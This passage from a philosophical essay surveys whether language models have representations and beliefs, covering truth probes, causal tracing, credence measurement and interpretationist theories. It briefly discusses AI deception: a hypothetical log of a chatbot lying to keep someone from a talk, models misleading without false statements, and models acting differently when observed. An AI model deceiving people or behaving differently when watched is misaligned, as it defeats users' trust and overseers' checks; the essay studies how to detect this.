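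Othello-GPT comes close to satisfying Shea's formula, since its states match the board and its success depends on that match. But Goldstein and Levinstein admit that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar that allows some sequences of moves and forbids others. A sceptic can therefore say that the model represents only facts about sequences.

### General-purpose models

The evidence about models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported in 2024 that probes could read the locations of places and the dates of events from the activations of Meta's Llama 2. When plotted, the locations formed a recognisable map of the world. This satisfies the information condition, but it does not show that the model uses the map.

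Since 2025, researchers have found more of the mechanisms inside such models. Sasha Boguraev and colleagues identified circuits (parts of a network that together do a particular job) for sentences such as "Which book did she read?", where "book" is the object of a verb that comes several words later. Geonhee Kim and colleagues found a circuit that handles syllogisms the same way whatever they are about. But information about the world stored elsewhere in the model could override this circuit when a valid conclusion was false, which suggests that the stored information affects what the model writes.

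Rishi Jha and colleagues found in 2025 that different models arrange their internal states so similarly that software can match them without being given any matched examples. Søgaard (2025) argues from similar results in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* Researchers can extract a bilingual dictionary by aligning the patterns a model learns for two languages, and can also align language models with models trained on images. Søgaard thinks this would be impossible if models learned only syntax, or only how words relate to other words. But the alignment is between two sets of representations, and he calls the reference it establishes "weak".

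Millière and Buckner (2026) conclude that the evidence for representations of syntax is converging. They consider it more controversial whether general-purpose models exploit structural similarities to the real world the way Othello-GPT exploits its structural similarity to the board.

### Can text connect a model to the world?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more Chinese characters. He called this the symbol grounding problem, and a system that learns only from text seems to face it too.

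Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a newer version in 2020. Two English speakers on neighbouring islands send each other messages by underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages. Then it cuts the cable and poses as one of them. If the other describes a new coconut catapult, the octopus may send back a plausible answer, but it has never seen a coconut, and its words seem to mean nothing to it.

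One reply is that a language model has indirect contact with the things its training text describes. People write about cats because there are cats, so cats are among the causes of what a model learns from text about them. Most people can think about quarks and ancient cities even though they know about them only through testimony and books. Goldstein and Levinstein add that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what was producing the messages, much as scientists do about things too small to see, but they are unsure whether it would represent the catapult.

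Harnad's own solution was to connect symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links one representation to another. In their thought experiment, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and engineers train a model to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The model would have far richer data than a language model, but would still learn only from records of other people's contact with the world. So a camera is not enough to make a model's states about things in the world, because they might only be about patterns of pixels. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) thinks the grounding problem remains unsolved, but agrees that connecting representations to one another cannot solve it.

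The indirect-contact reply shows that text carries information about the world. But most of the theories above require more than information, such as a function, to determine what a model's states are about.

### "It was only trained to predict words"

Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots" in 2021, meaning that they reproduce patterns of words without understanding them. In terms of functions, the objection is that training preserves whatever helps a model predict the next word, so the model's states have the function of tracking words and cannot represent anything else.

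Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model can represent the world as a means of predicting text. A model that tracks how objects fall will do better at completing a physics textbook. The frog's brain state helped frogs reproduce by tracking flies rather than offspring, and a model's state might similarly help predict words by tracking something other than words.

Whether training selects for this is harder to establish, because a state that tracks talks would help predict text about as well as one that tracks sentences about talks. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that next-word prediction is not a suitable objective for giving states functions that involve the world.

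Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore concerns the training that follows. *The Vector Grounding Problem*, in its final version (2026), requires that a state carry information about the world and have a history of selection that gave it the function of doing so. Suppose developers check a chatbot's answers against a real calendar and reward the correct ones. Success now depends on whether there is a talk rather than on whether the answer sounds like something people write. If an internal state survives this training because it carries information about the talk, then carrying that information is its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may be enough in restricted domains such as board games.

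The argument depends on what developers actually reward. People who rate answers often can't check them, and may prefer answers that sound confident or agree with their own views. Training on these ratings would favour states that track what raters like. Those states would still be about something outside the text, but they would be about the raters rather than the talk.

Søgaard raises a different objection. Suppose developers train a model further, but it already performs so well that nothing in it changes. On this account, the trained model's states would be about the world, while those of an identical copy saved beforehand would not. Engineers copy models all the time, so unlike Swampman, this case could actually happen. A defender of historical theories could accept the result, as Millikan does for Swampman, or say that training also selects the states it leaves in place because they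 work.

### Function from deployment

A proposal from 2026, *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, avoids the problem of identical copies by giving up history. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's past.) AI systems are artefacts, and people's intentions can give artefacts their functions. The proposal has two definitions:

- A system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
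- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that a university uses to answer questions about events such as talks has the function of answering them correctly, even if its developers trained it only to predict text. If an internal state helps it do so by carrying information about a particular talk, that state has the function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents the talk if it fails to do so.

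On this proposal, these states can have functions that depend on intentions even though nobody designs them individually or knows what most of them do. Roman concrete is the proposal's example. It lasts unusually well in seawater because its minerals form tiny plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about the plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, and the minerals served that purpose by forming the plates.

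The main argument for deployment functions is that they suit the question interpretability researchers usually ask, which is why a model succeeds or fails at its current task. Its training may have favoured something different.

The proposal has its own problems. If two companies use identical copies of a model for different jobs, the same internal state could be about different things in each. Animals have no deployers, so they would need a separate theory. And content that depends on users' intentions looks a lot like the derived aboutness that Searle already accepted computers could have.

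A model's states may also have contents that match no human concept. In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that unusual training could produce "alien" contents, because a model might track whatever helps it predict text or earn rewards. The state that our investigator labelled "there is a talk on Friday" might instead track whether the calendar has an entry, or whether the person asking expects a talk. She could distinguish these possibilities by testing the chatbot when the calendar is wrong or the person is mistaken. Even if the state turned out to be about the talk, she would still need a theory of belief to decide whether the chatbot believed there was one.

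## Belief as an internal representation

Suppose the investigator has settled that a state inside the chatbot is about Friday's talk. Representationalists think she then has one more thing to establish, which is whether the state plays the role of a belief. Jerry Fodor defended the best-known version of this view:

*S believes that p if and only if S has an internal token that means p and plays the belief role.*

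"Token" here means a particular physical item, such as a pattern of neural activity, not a piece of text. The belief role is roughly the one functionalists describe, in which perception and inference produce beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce action. Philosophers often picture such roles as boxes. Steffi believes Paul is staying at home if a token meaning "Paul stays at home" is in her belief box, and she wants him to stay at home if it is in her desire box. The boxes stand for ways of functioning, not places in the brain.

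### The language of thought

Fodor also held that these tokens form a language of thought. Like sentences, they have meaningful parts, and the meaning of each token depends on what its parts mean and how they are arranged.

He argued for this partly from the productivity of thought. People have finite brains but can think a virtually unlimited number of new thoughts, such as that a frog once sold Galileo a thermostat. They could do this if they built thoughts from a limited stock of concepts, using rules they can apply repeatedly.

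Fodor also argued from systematicity. Millière and Buckner give the example that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". Fodor thought the same holds for thinking. If the two thoughts were unrelated states, some people would be able to have one but not the other, just as a tourist who has memorised a few phrases might know one sentence but not the other. If the thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order, we would expect the two abilities to go together.

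Both arguments support the claim that thoughts have parts that can recombine. They give less support to the claim that thoughts resemble sentences, because the parts of a map can recombine too. A map that can show the church north of the pub can also show the pub north of the church. Chalmers counts the map-like representations in mice as having content about the world, even though they are nothing like sentences.

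Fodor's definition also doesn't easily account for how many beliefs people have. Most people believe that Galileo never rode a bicycle, but few have ever had the thought, so most presumably have no token for it. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, and no brain could store all of those. Defenders usually reply that people have tokens for a core of beliefs and can quickly infer the rest. That seems right, but it means that a person can have some beliefs just by being disposed to infer them.

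### Can a neural network have thoughts with parts?

In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural network models of the mind either could not explain systematicity or could explain it only by implementing a system of structured symbols. In the second case, the explanation would lie in the symbols rather than in the network that implemented them.

Suppose a language model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in France. To represent who lives where, it must link each person to the right country as well as represent the concepts *Greg*, *Maria*, *Italy* and *France*. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that models do this by adding a matching marker to the activations for each person and their country. In 2024 Feng and colleagues used these markers to read whole propositions from a model. They trained one probe to find names and another to find countries, then used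 a third to match each name to its country.

This is a mechanism for combining the same parts in different ways. Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether such mechanisms amount to a language of thought. The dilemma does not count against machine belief, because a network that implements structured symbols may have exactly the tokens that Fodor's account requires.

### The argument that networks contain no beliefs

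Around 1990 William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued that eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs, is true if human memory works like a certain kind of neural network.

Their argument starts from the ordinary view that someone can gain or lose one belief while keeping nearly all the others, and can act on one belief and not another. Suppose Alice believes that she can send email from her office, and also believes that she can talk to her research assistant there. She wants to do both, and either would be reason enough to go. If she goes, people assume there is a fact about which belief she acted on.

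The three then trained a small network to judge sixteen statements, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false. They trained another on the same statements plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The two sets of weights differed throughout. No part of either network stored just one statement, and the same weights contributed to all the answers, so it made no sense to ask which stored statement had produced a given answer. The argument runs:

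1. If people have beliefs, those beliefs are separate states that can each cause behaviour.
2. If memory is a network of this kind, it contains no such states.
3. So if memory is a network of this kind, people have no beliefs.

Chalmers would reject the first premise, because he thinks attitudes can be central to explaining a system even if nothing in its design is built around them. A follower of Fodor can't say this. On Fodor's account a belief is a separate token, so whether a network has beliefs depends on whether it contains such tokens.

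### Facts that researchers can edit

In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris inside a language model called GPT-J. They used a method called causal tracing:

1. Give the model "The Eiffel Tower is in", so that it answers "Paris", and record its activations.
2. Run it again, but corrupt the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer answers "Paris".
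3. Restore the original activations a few at a time, and see which ones bring "Paris" back.

Apart from activations just before the output, certain activations in a middle layer had the most effect on the model's answer. Researchers can then adjust the weights there until the model answers "Rome" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is. Chalmers finds it more interesting that the edited model also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. Changing one stored item changed the model's answer to a related practical question, as a change of belief would.

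But the edit did not have all the effects that a change of belief should have. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower". The effect of an edit can also depend on the word used, since models handle "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. The researchers seem to have edited something narrower than a belief, such as a link from one phrase to another.

Other work undermines the inference that a distributed representation cannot be a separate one. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues studied the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-encodes activations so that very few units are active at once. The autoencoder had 34 million units, and just under half seemed to have an interpretable meaning. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in Claude, the model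 kept talking about the bridge. That activity is spread over thousands of numbers in Claude, yet the researchers could still pick it out and manipulate it.

These findings show that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not generalise from their small network to all networks, but not that language models have beliefs. Most of the units seem to stand for concepts rather than propositions, and the bridge unit also responds to other bridges.

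### Truth probes and the word "not"

If a model has beliefs, it might internally represent the statements it processes as true or false. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell looked for such a representation in 2023. They collected about 6,000 statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", on six topics and trained probes to tell the true ones from the false ones using only a model's activations. The probes worked well even on topics they had not been trained on.

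Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta. The original statements contained almost no negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested the probes on those. About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at three layers.

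| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts, after more training | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies, after more training | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Five of the six scores on negated statements were worse than guessing. The extra training helped only a little, even though it included the original version of every test statement and negated statements on the other topic. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, since it would have been wrong wherever it had previously been right. The actual scores fall between that and guessing, so the probes were probably responding to a mixture of features that correlated with truth in the original statements.

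Levinstein and Herrmann list several properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, including "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". More varied training statements would rule out some of these, but not all. Researchers need training statements whose truth they already know, and those tend to appear in textbooks and be widely accepted. They can't safely include a disputed claim such as "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase".

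Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to avoid this problem in 2022 with a method that needs no labels. They gave the model pairs consisting of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻, and trained a probe *p* to minimise the sum of two penalties:

*(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²*

The first term penalises a probe if its probabilities for a statement and its negation do not add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities near 0.5. A probe that gives 0.99 to every statement without a "not" and 0.01 to every statement with one gets a total penalty of just 0.0001, though it has learned nothing about truth. Levinstein and Herrmann found that their probes usually did something like this, even after a correction meant to hide which sentences contained negations. The probes' accuracy was only 50% to 57%.

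The experiments showed that these probes could not read a model's beliefs. They did not settle whether LLaMA had beliefs, and Levinstein and Herrmann think a model might well track truth.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

The same two philosophers later proposed a standard for better methods. According to Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions:

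- **Accuracy.** The state should usually be right about things the model is in a position to know. A state that marked whatever is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories would fail, however consistent it was.
- **Coherence.** The state should respect logic and ignore changes of wording. It fails if it marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true and "The dog is to the left of the cup" as false.
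- **Uniformity.** The same method of reading the state should work on every subject. It fails if a pattern that means "true" for cities means "false" for plants.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state, in the way a believer would, to decide what to output. A state fails if researchers can reverse it without affecting anything the model does.

An example from their earlier paper shows why use matters. Someone whose uncle always gives wrong stock tips can make accurate predictions by predicting the opposite of each tip. These predictions are based entirely on what the uncle says, but they are not his beliefs, because he buys stocks according to his own tips. Similarly, a probe can extract accurate predictions from a model that does not use them.

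Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy even though people can have reasonable beliefs that are false. They considered requiring reasonableness instead, but it is harder to test, and true beliefs do more to explain why a model succeeds. Uniformity is the condition most open to doubt as a part of what belief is, and they admit that it is pragmatic. A model that tracked truth differently for each subject might still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no general way to read them.

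Whether a model uses a representation as a belief is the hardest thing to test. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark edited the activations that seemed to mark a statement as true or false, and checked whether this changed the model's answer when they asked if the statement was true. But beliefs should also affect what a model does when nobody asks about them, and that effect depends on the model's goals. More accurate beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one achieve their goals, but the two would behave very differently.

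### What newer probes achieve

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the negation failures came from the models rather than the probes. They trained four simple kinds of probe on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negated versions. The probes worked on the negated statements for none of six topics with Llama-2-7B, four with Llama-3.1-8B, five with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the version of that larger model trained to follow instructions.

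Bao and colleagues counted a probe as successful on a topic if its AUROC was above 0.5. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random true statement than to a random false one, so a probe barely better than guessing could pass. Still, the trend suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. A control experiment also suggests that the probes detected something already present in the trained model. When the researchers replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random ones, the AUROC on statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

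In 2024, Lennart Bürger and colleagues offered an explanation for the earlier failures. They found two directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. One works for statements in general, while the other reverses when a sentence contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences cannot distinguish the two directions, so it may rely on the second and misclassify negated sentences.

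Probes have not become dependable lie detectors. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful achieved an average AUROC of 0.82. Their best method, which reached 0.88, also relied on asking, but used a model they had trained to be honest. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, adds that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false. Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss this kind of deception.

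### Logging a machine's thoughts

Truth probes look for one attitude, belief, towards statements that researchers choose in advance. Chalmers wants much more. He distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which identifies the concepts a system is using, from propositional interpretability, which identifies its attitudes and their full contents. The long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's most important attitudes. His sample is for a chess program. It records the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and the move. A log for the chatbot that misinforms Paul might look like this:

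```
Judgement (credence 0.95): There is a talk on Friday.
Goal: Paul stays away from the talk.
Judgement (credence 0.8): If I say there is no talk, he will stay away.
Action: I say there is no talk.
```

Nobody can yet produce a reliable log like this, but one would come close to settling whether the chatbot deceived Paul, at least for anyone who accepted that the logged states were real attitudes.

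Chalmers finds that causal tracing handles only one fact at a time and needs many runs of the model for each. Researchers must know which fact they are looking for, so the method would never reveal a thought they had not anticipated. It has also been used only for belief or knowledge, although he suggests that researchers might extend it to goals.

Standard probes are also limited, because each proposition needs its own probe. Training them requires examples whose truth is known, which are easy to get in a board game but hard to get in the real world. It is not obvious how to build a probe for goals without already knowing some of the system's goals. The method of Feng and colleagues reduces the need for separate probes by building propositions out of names and countries, but it works only within a small, fixed vocabulary.

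A probe that successfully predicts truth might be detecting an attitude other than belief. Keeling and Street (2024) point out in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that if a model happened to want true things more strongly than false ones, a probe could predict truth from the model's desires.

### Measuring credences

The log above gives the chatbot a credence of 0.95, but it is unclear how anyone could measure that. Bets, the standard way to measure a person's credence, don't help if the model can't be paid and may not care about money. Keeling and Street examine three alternatives and find problems with all of them.

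Researchers can prompt the model for a confidence estimate. But software picks each token partly at random, so the same prompt might produce 95% one time and 80% another.

They can instead ask the same question many times. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 answers out of 100, perhaps its credence is about 0.95. The trouble is that the spread of answers depends on a setting called temperature, *T*, which the user chooses. The software turns the model's raw score *x*ₖ for each token into a probability:

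*pₖ = exp(xₖ / T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ / T)*

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only likely answers, and "Yes" has a probability of 0.75 at a temperature of 1. The same scores give "Yes" a probability of 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.63 at a temperature of 2. The model has not changed, so these probabilities can't all be its credence. Keeling and Street allow that 1 might be the natural setting, because developers normally use it in training. But they say someone would still need to explain why the spread of answers should reflect the model's confidence.

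The remaining method reads the credence directly from the token probabilities. This needs a "bridge principle" connecting probabilities of words to degrees of belief in propositions. Suppose that, when asked whether Fincher directed the film, a model gives "Yes" 0.60, "Absolutely" 0.10, "No" 0.10, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant words 0.08. Three possible principles are:

- **Simple:** the credence is the probability of "Yes", which is 0.60. This ignores "Absolutely", which means the same thing here.
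- **Additive:** the credence is the total for all the words that mean yes, which is 0.70. But the total for no is only 0.10, so the two credences do not add up to 1.
- **Normalised:** the credence is the total for yes divided by the total for yes and no together, which is 0.70 / 0.80, or 0.875. This leaves out "Probably", which is also a sensible answer.

There is no obvious way to include the answer "Probably", because it expresses a degree of confidence and also has its own probability. Rewording the question can also change all the numbers. Keeling and Street conclude that models may have credences but that the figures researchers report for them could be generally false.

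Probes do not solve the problem of measuring how strongly a model believes a statement, because a probe is trained to be accurate itself, whatever the model's confidence. The method of Burns and colleagues also pushes every answer towards 0 or 1, so at best it could show which statements a model believes, but not how strongly.

### Does behaviour come first?

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that internal findings like these are too fragile to establish what a model believes. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent, and reason and act accordingly, without believing it. Acceptance guides action and has to be fairly consistent, so a state could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions and still be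 acceptance rather than belief.

Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the situation. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas what someone accepts depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to begin by observing a model's behaviour while varying its instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the conversation it can see.

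Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric fields. Neuroscientists first studied the fish using signals that covered the whole body. They realised that prey produce small, local signals only after watching the fish hunt. When they tested signals like these, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

This is a good argument against relying on probes alone, and Friedman and Duede do not claim that work on internal mechanisms is worthless. Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside language models because the models' behaviour was so limited. That reason is weaker now that developers give models tools and let them carry out long tasks.

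The best reply is that behaviour is ambiguous too. A model can give the right answers for the wrong reasons, so Millière and Buckner recommend experiments on internal mechanisms as well as behavioural tests. Deception makes the problem worse, because a successful deceiver behaves like an honest speaker. Friedman and Duede themselves mention that a model might act differently when it detects that someone is observing it.

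The barrister's case also suggests a way to combine the two methods. The investigator could tell the chatbot in some conversations that a mistake about Friday would be trivial, and in others that it would be very serious, without giving it any new evidence about the talk. The state marking the talk as real would look more like a belief if it stayed the same while the chatbot grew more cautious, and more like acceptance if it changed with the stakes. To run this test, she would need to watch the chatbot's behaviour and compare its activations across contexts.

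## Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Representationalists treat the chatbot's behaviour only as evidence about a belief inside it. Dispositionalists and interpretationists think that a belief consists in the right pattern in what one does or would do. On their views, an investigator could establish that the chatbot believes there is a talk on Friday without finding an internal token with that meaning.

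### Dispositions

A disposition is a tendency to do something under certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if someone dropped it. Robert Stalnaker's dispositional account, which *AI Wellbeing* quotes, defines belief and desire together. Roughly:

- *Someone believes that p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to get her what she wants, supposing that p and her other beliefs were true.*
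- *Someone desires that p if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to make p true, supposing that her beliefs were true.*

A caretaker smells ammonia and opens a window. If a bottle were leaking, opening the window would tend to get her the clean air she wants, so her readiness to open it is part of her believing that a bottle is leaking.

Because each definition mentions the other attitude, we can never tell from a single act what someone believes. Steffi tells Paul the same thing whether she is lying or mistaken. But if she believes there is a talk, she will also direct the speaker to the right room and tell the people she does want there when to come.

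Dispositionalism easily accounts for the belief that Galileo never rode a bicycle, which was awkward for Fodor's theory. Most people would say he never did if asked, and would be puzzled by a portrait of him on one. On the dispositionalist view, being disposed to react in these ways is enough to have the belief.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a broader version. He includes dispositions to make inferences and have conscious feelings as well as dispositions to outward behaviour, but excludes brain states and the low-level organisation that produces these dispositions. He calls any view on which belief depends only on such surface facts "superficialism", and he compares beliefs to personality traits. Being an extravert is just tending to act, think and feel in outgoing ways, even though something in the extravert's brain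 causes those tendencies.

Schwitzgebel also asks why people care about beliefs. Suppose Trina believes something, and Jordan has all the same dispositions but a very different inner architecture. A strict representationalist would say that Jordan merely "schmelieves" it. People would soon want a word for what Trina and Jordan have in common, because it lets them predict what either will do. Schwitzgebel thinks "belief" is already that word.

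On this view, someone can be in between believing something and not believing it. Suppose the bridge on Paul's way to work has closed. He would say so if asked, and he has warned his colleagues, but three mornings in a row he drives up to the barrier. A representationalist would probably say that Paul has stored the belief but keeps failing to retrieve it. Schwitzgebel would say that Paul has some of the dispositions of a believer and lacks others, and that once we have described which ones, there is no further fact about whether he believes the bridge is closed. Psychologists could still discover why he keeps forgetting, but on Schwitzgebel's view this would only explain why his dispositions are mixed.

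### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Interpretationists start from the person trying to make sense of a system. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its next move, and described three strategies, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, the player works out the move from the laws of nature and the machine's exact physical state, following the electricity through every circuit. This would work in principle, but the calculation would be far too long to do in practice. People usually take the physical stance only to predict breakdowns, such as that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in.

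Someone predicting a chess program's moves from the design stance ignores the computer's physics and works through the program's instructions, assuming that every part does its job. The prediction will be wrong if a part fails. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way.

From the intentional stance, she assumes that the machine has information about where the pieces are and has the goals of winning and keeping its queen, then works out the most rational move. If she attacks its queen and only one move saves it, she expects that move. She can make this prediction in seconds, but it will be wrong if the machine breaks down or a flaw in its program makes it overlook the threat.

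She can switch between stances whenever she likes. Dennett recommends the intentional stance for playing against the machine, the design stance for improving it and the physical stance for repairing it.

In 1971 he did not claim that the computer really had beliefs. He thought the predictions would be the same whether people called its information "beliefs" or "belief-analogues". Ten years later he made the stronger claim, quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

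### Real patterns

Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) responds to the objection that this view makes beliefs just useful fictions. He argued that a pattern in some data is real if the data can be described more briefly than by listing all of it, whether or not anyone has found that description.

He illustrated this with rows of dots resembling bar codes. Suppose 900 dots alternate between ten black and ten white, except that a faulty printer has flipped nine of them. Listing every dot takes 900 binary digits. It is shorter to state the rule and list the nine exceptions, which take only 90 digits because ten are enough to identify any position. Because this shorter description exists, the pattern is real despite the errors. If a coin toss had decided the colour of each dot, there would be no shorter description and no pattern. Beliefs can likewise be real even if people sometimes act against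 them, as long as stating the pattern and its exceptions is still shorter than listing everything people do.

Dennett also imagined a Game of Life grid big enough to contain a chess computer. Someone who knew only the rules for cells could predict the computer's moves by updating an enormous number of cells at every step, while someone who recognised that it was playing chess could simply look for good moves. The second person would sometimes be wrong, but she would have noticed a real pattern that the first person missed.

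Two interpreters might find different but about equally good patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own exceptions. Dennett accepted that there might then be no fact about which interpreter was right.

### Interpreting a stranger

Donald Davidson asked how someone could come to understand a speaker of an unknown language. Suppose Kurt says "Es regnet" whenever it is raining near him. A listener could work out what his words mean if she knew what he believed, or the reverse, but she knows neither, so she has to work out both together. Davidson called this radical interpretation. She does it by assuming that Kurt is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. Davidson held that there is nothing more to Kurt's beliefs than a fully informed interpreter could learn.

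David Lewis gave his interpreter much more information in a 1974 paper also called "Radical Interpretation". She knows every physical fact about the person, including what is happening inside his head, but she still has to find the beliefs and desires that make best sense of him as a rational agent.

The two kinds of interpretation can give different results. Schwitzgebel imagines a block of solid balsa wood that would always act and react like someone who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous. Such a block is presumably impossible, but if only behaviour and surroundings count, it would have that belief. If her standards covered how a system produces its behaviour, an interpreter with Lewis's information could deny that the wood has this belief and that Block's look-up-table machine has any beliefs. She could also use a chatbot's activations as evidence without requiring a separate token for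 each belief. Friedman and Duede want investigators to begin with behaviour, but this advice about method leaves open which facts make it true that a system believes something.

Even an interpreter who looks only at behaviour can consider what a system would do in other circumstances, as well as what it has done so far. If a chatbot answers honestly today but would answer differently if nobody were checking, that difference is part of the pattern.

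Davidson also argued, in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), that belief requires language:

1. To have beliefs, a creature must grasp that a belief can be false.
2. Only a creature that can interpret what others say can grasp this.
3. So only creatures with language have beliefs.

He supported the first premise with the example of surprise. Someone who thinks there is a coin in her pocket, and finds the pocket empty, is surprised because she realises her belief was false. He supported the second by arguing that the contrast between what is true and what someone takes to be true arises when people interpret one another's words.

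The first premise seems too demanding. A dog barking up the wrong tree will run to another if it smells the cat there, so it can apparently correct itself without having any idea of what a belief is. Dennett points out that if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, everyone knows which way it will go, because they credit it with something like beliefs about both.

Davidson's view seems at first to make language models better candidates for belief than dogs, because they can discuss false beliefs fluently. But he also thought that speakers learn what is true or false by responding to the same objects in a shared world, and a model that deals only in text has no contact with those objects.

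### Three arguments that language models have beliefs

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, state interpretationism in a way that makes it easier to apply to new systems. A system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. How well it does so depends on the combination of its accuracy, the range of circumstances it makes predictions about, and how easy those predictions are to derive. "The apple fell because it wanted to" is a poor explanation because nobody can specify in advance when an apple wants to fall. "She bought coffee because she wanted some" is a good one because it also predicts that she will stop after a few cups and may want more tomorrow.

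Their own argument concerns newly coined names. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the committee behind the Reign of Terror, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. The argument runs:

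1. "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre in this text.
2. A new name refers to someone only if something or someone intends it to.
3. No human being supplied that intention.
4. So GPT-4 did.

If a language model were like a library, its words would get their meaning from the people who wrote the books. This explains how existing words have meaning in new sentences, but it doesn't explain this name for Robespierre, which nobody in the training text had used for him.

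The third premise is open to doubt, because the user asked for a made-up name and presumably intended it to refer to whomever the model chose. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the name would still have referred to Robespierre if a random process had produced the same prompt, though not everyone will share that intuition. They also reject the idea that readers supply the meaning. If a frog evolved to make a noise like "rain" only on nights before rain, people could learn about the weather from it, but the frog would not be using an English word.

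*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* proposes another source of meaning, the intentions behind the system's design. Lederman and Mahowald object that two teams might build the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's text meant anything. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) agree that meaning requires certain intentions, but deny that models could plausibly have them and conclude that the text has no literal meaning. Lederman and Mahowald claim only that their case is some evidence for attitudes in models, and because it can be resisted in so many ways, it is probably not strong evidence.

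Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman compare psychology with other sciences. Goldstein summarises their view, "objective interpretationism", in a comment on the Substack newsletter of pauldfr. Applied to language models, it gives this argument:

1. The things a science describes exist if and only if they are part of its best theory of its data, as tectonic plates are part of the best theory of geology.
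2. The data of psychology are behaviour.
3. The best theory of language models' behaviour includes beliefs and desires.
4. So language models have beliefs and desires.

Nobody thinks that tectonic plates exist only in an "as if" sense, and Goldstein sees no reason to say that about beliefs either. pauldfr replied that scientists believe in plates because they take them to be real causes. Goldstein could answer with the difference-making account of causation, on which a belief might make a difference to what a model writes even if no single item inside the model corresponds to it. The second premise is harder to defend, since many psychologists count brain recordings as data, as well as behaviour. If they are right, the best theory might have to describe what is inside a system as well as what it does.

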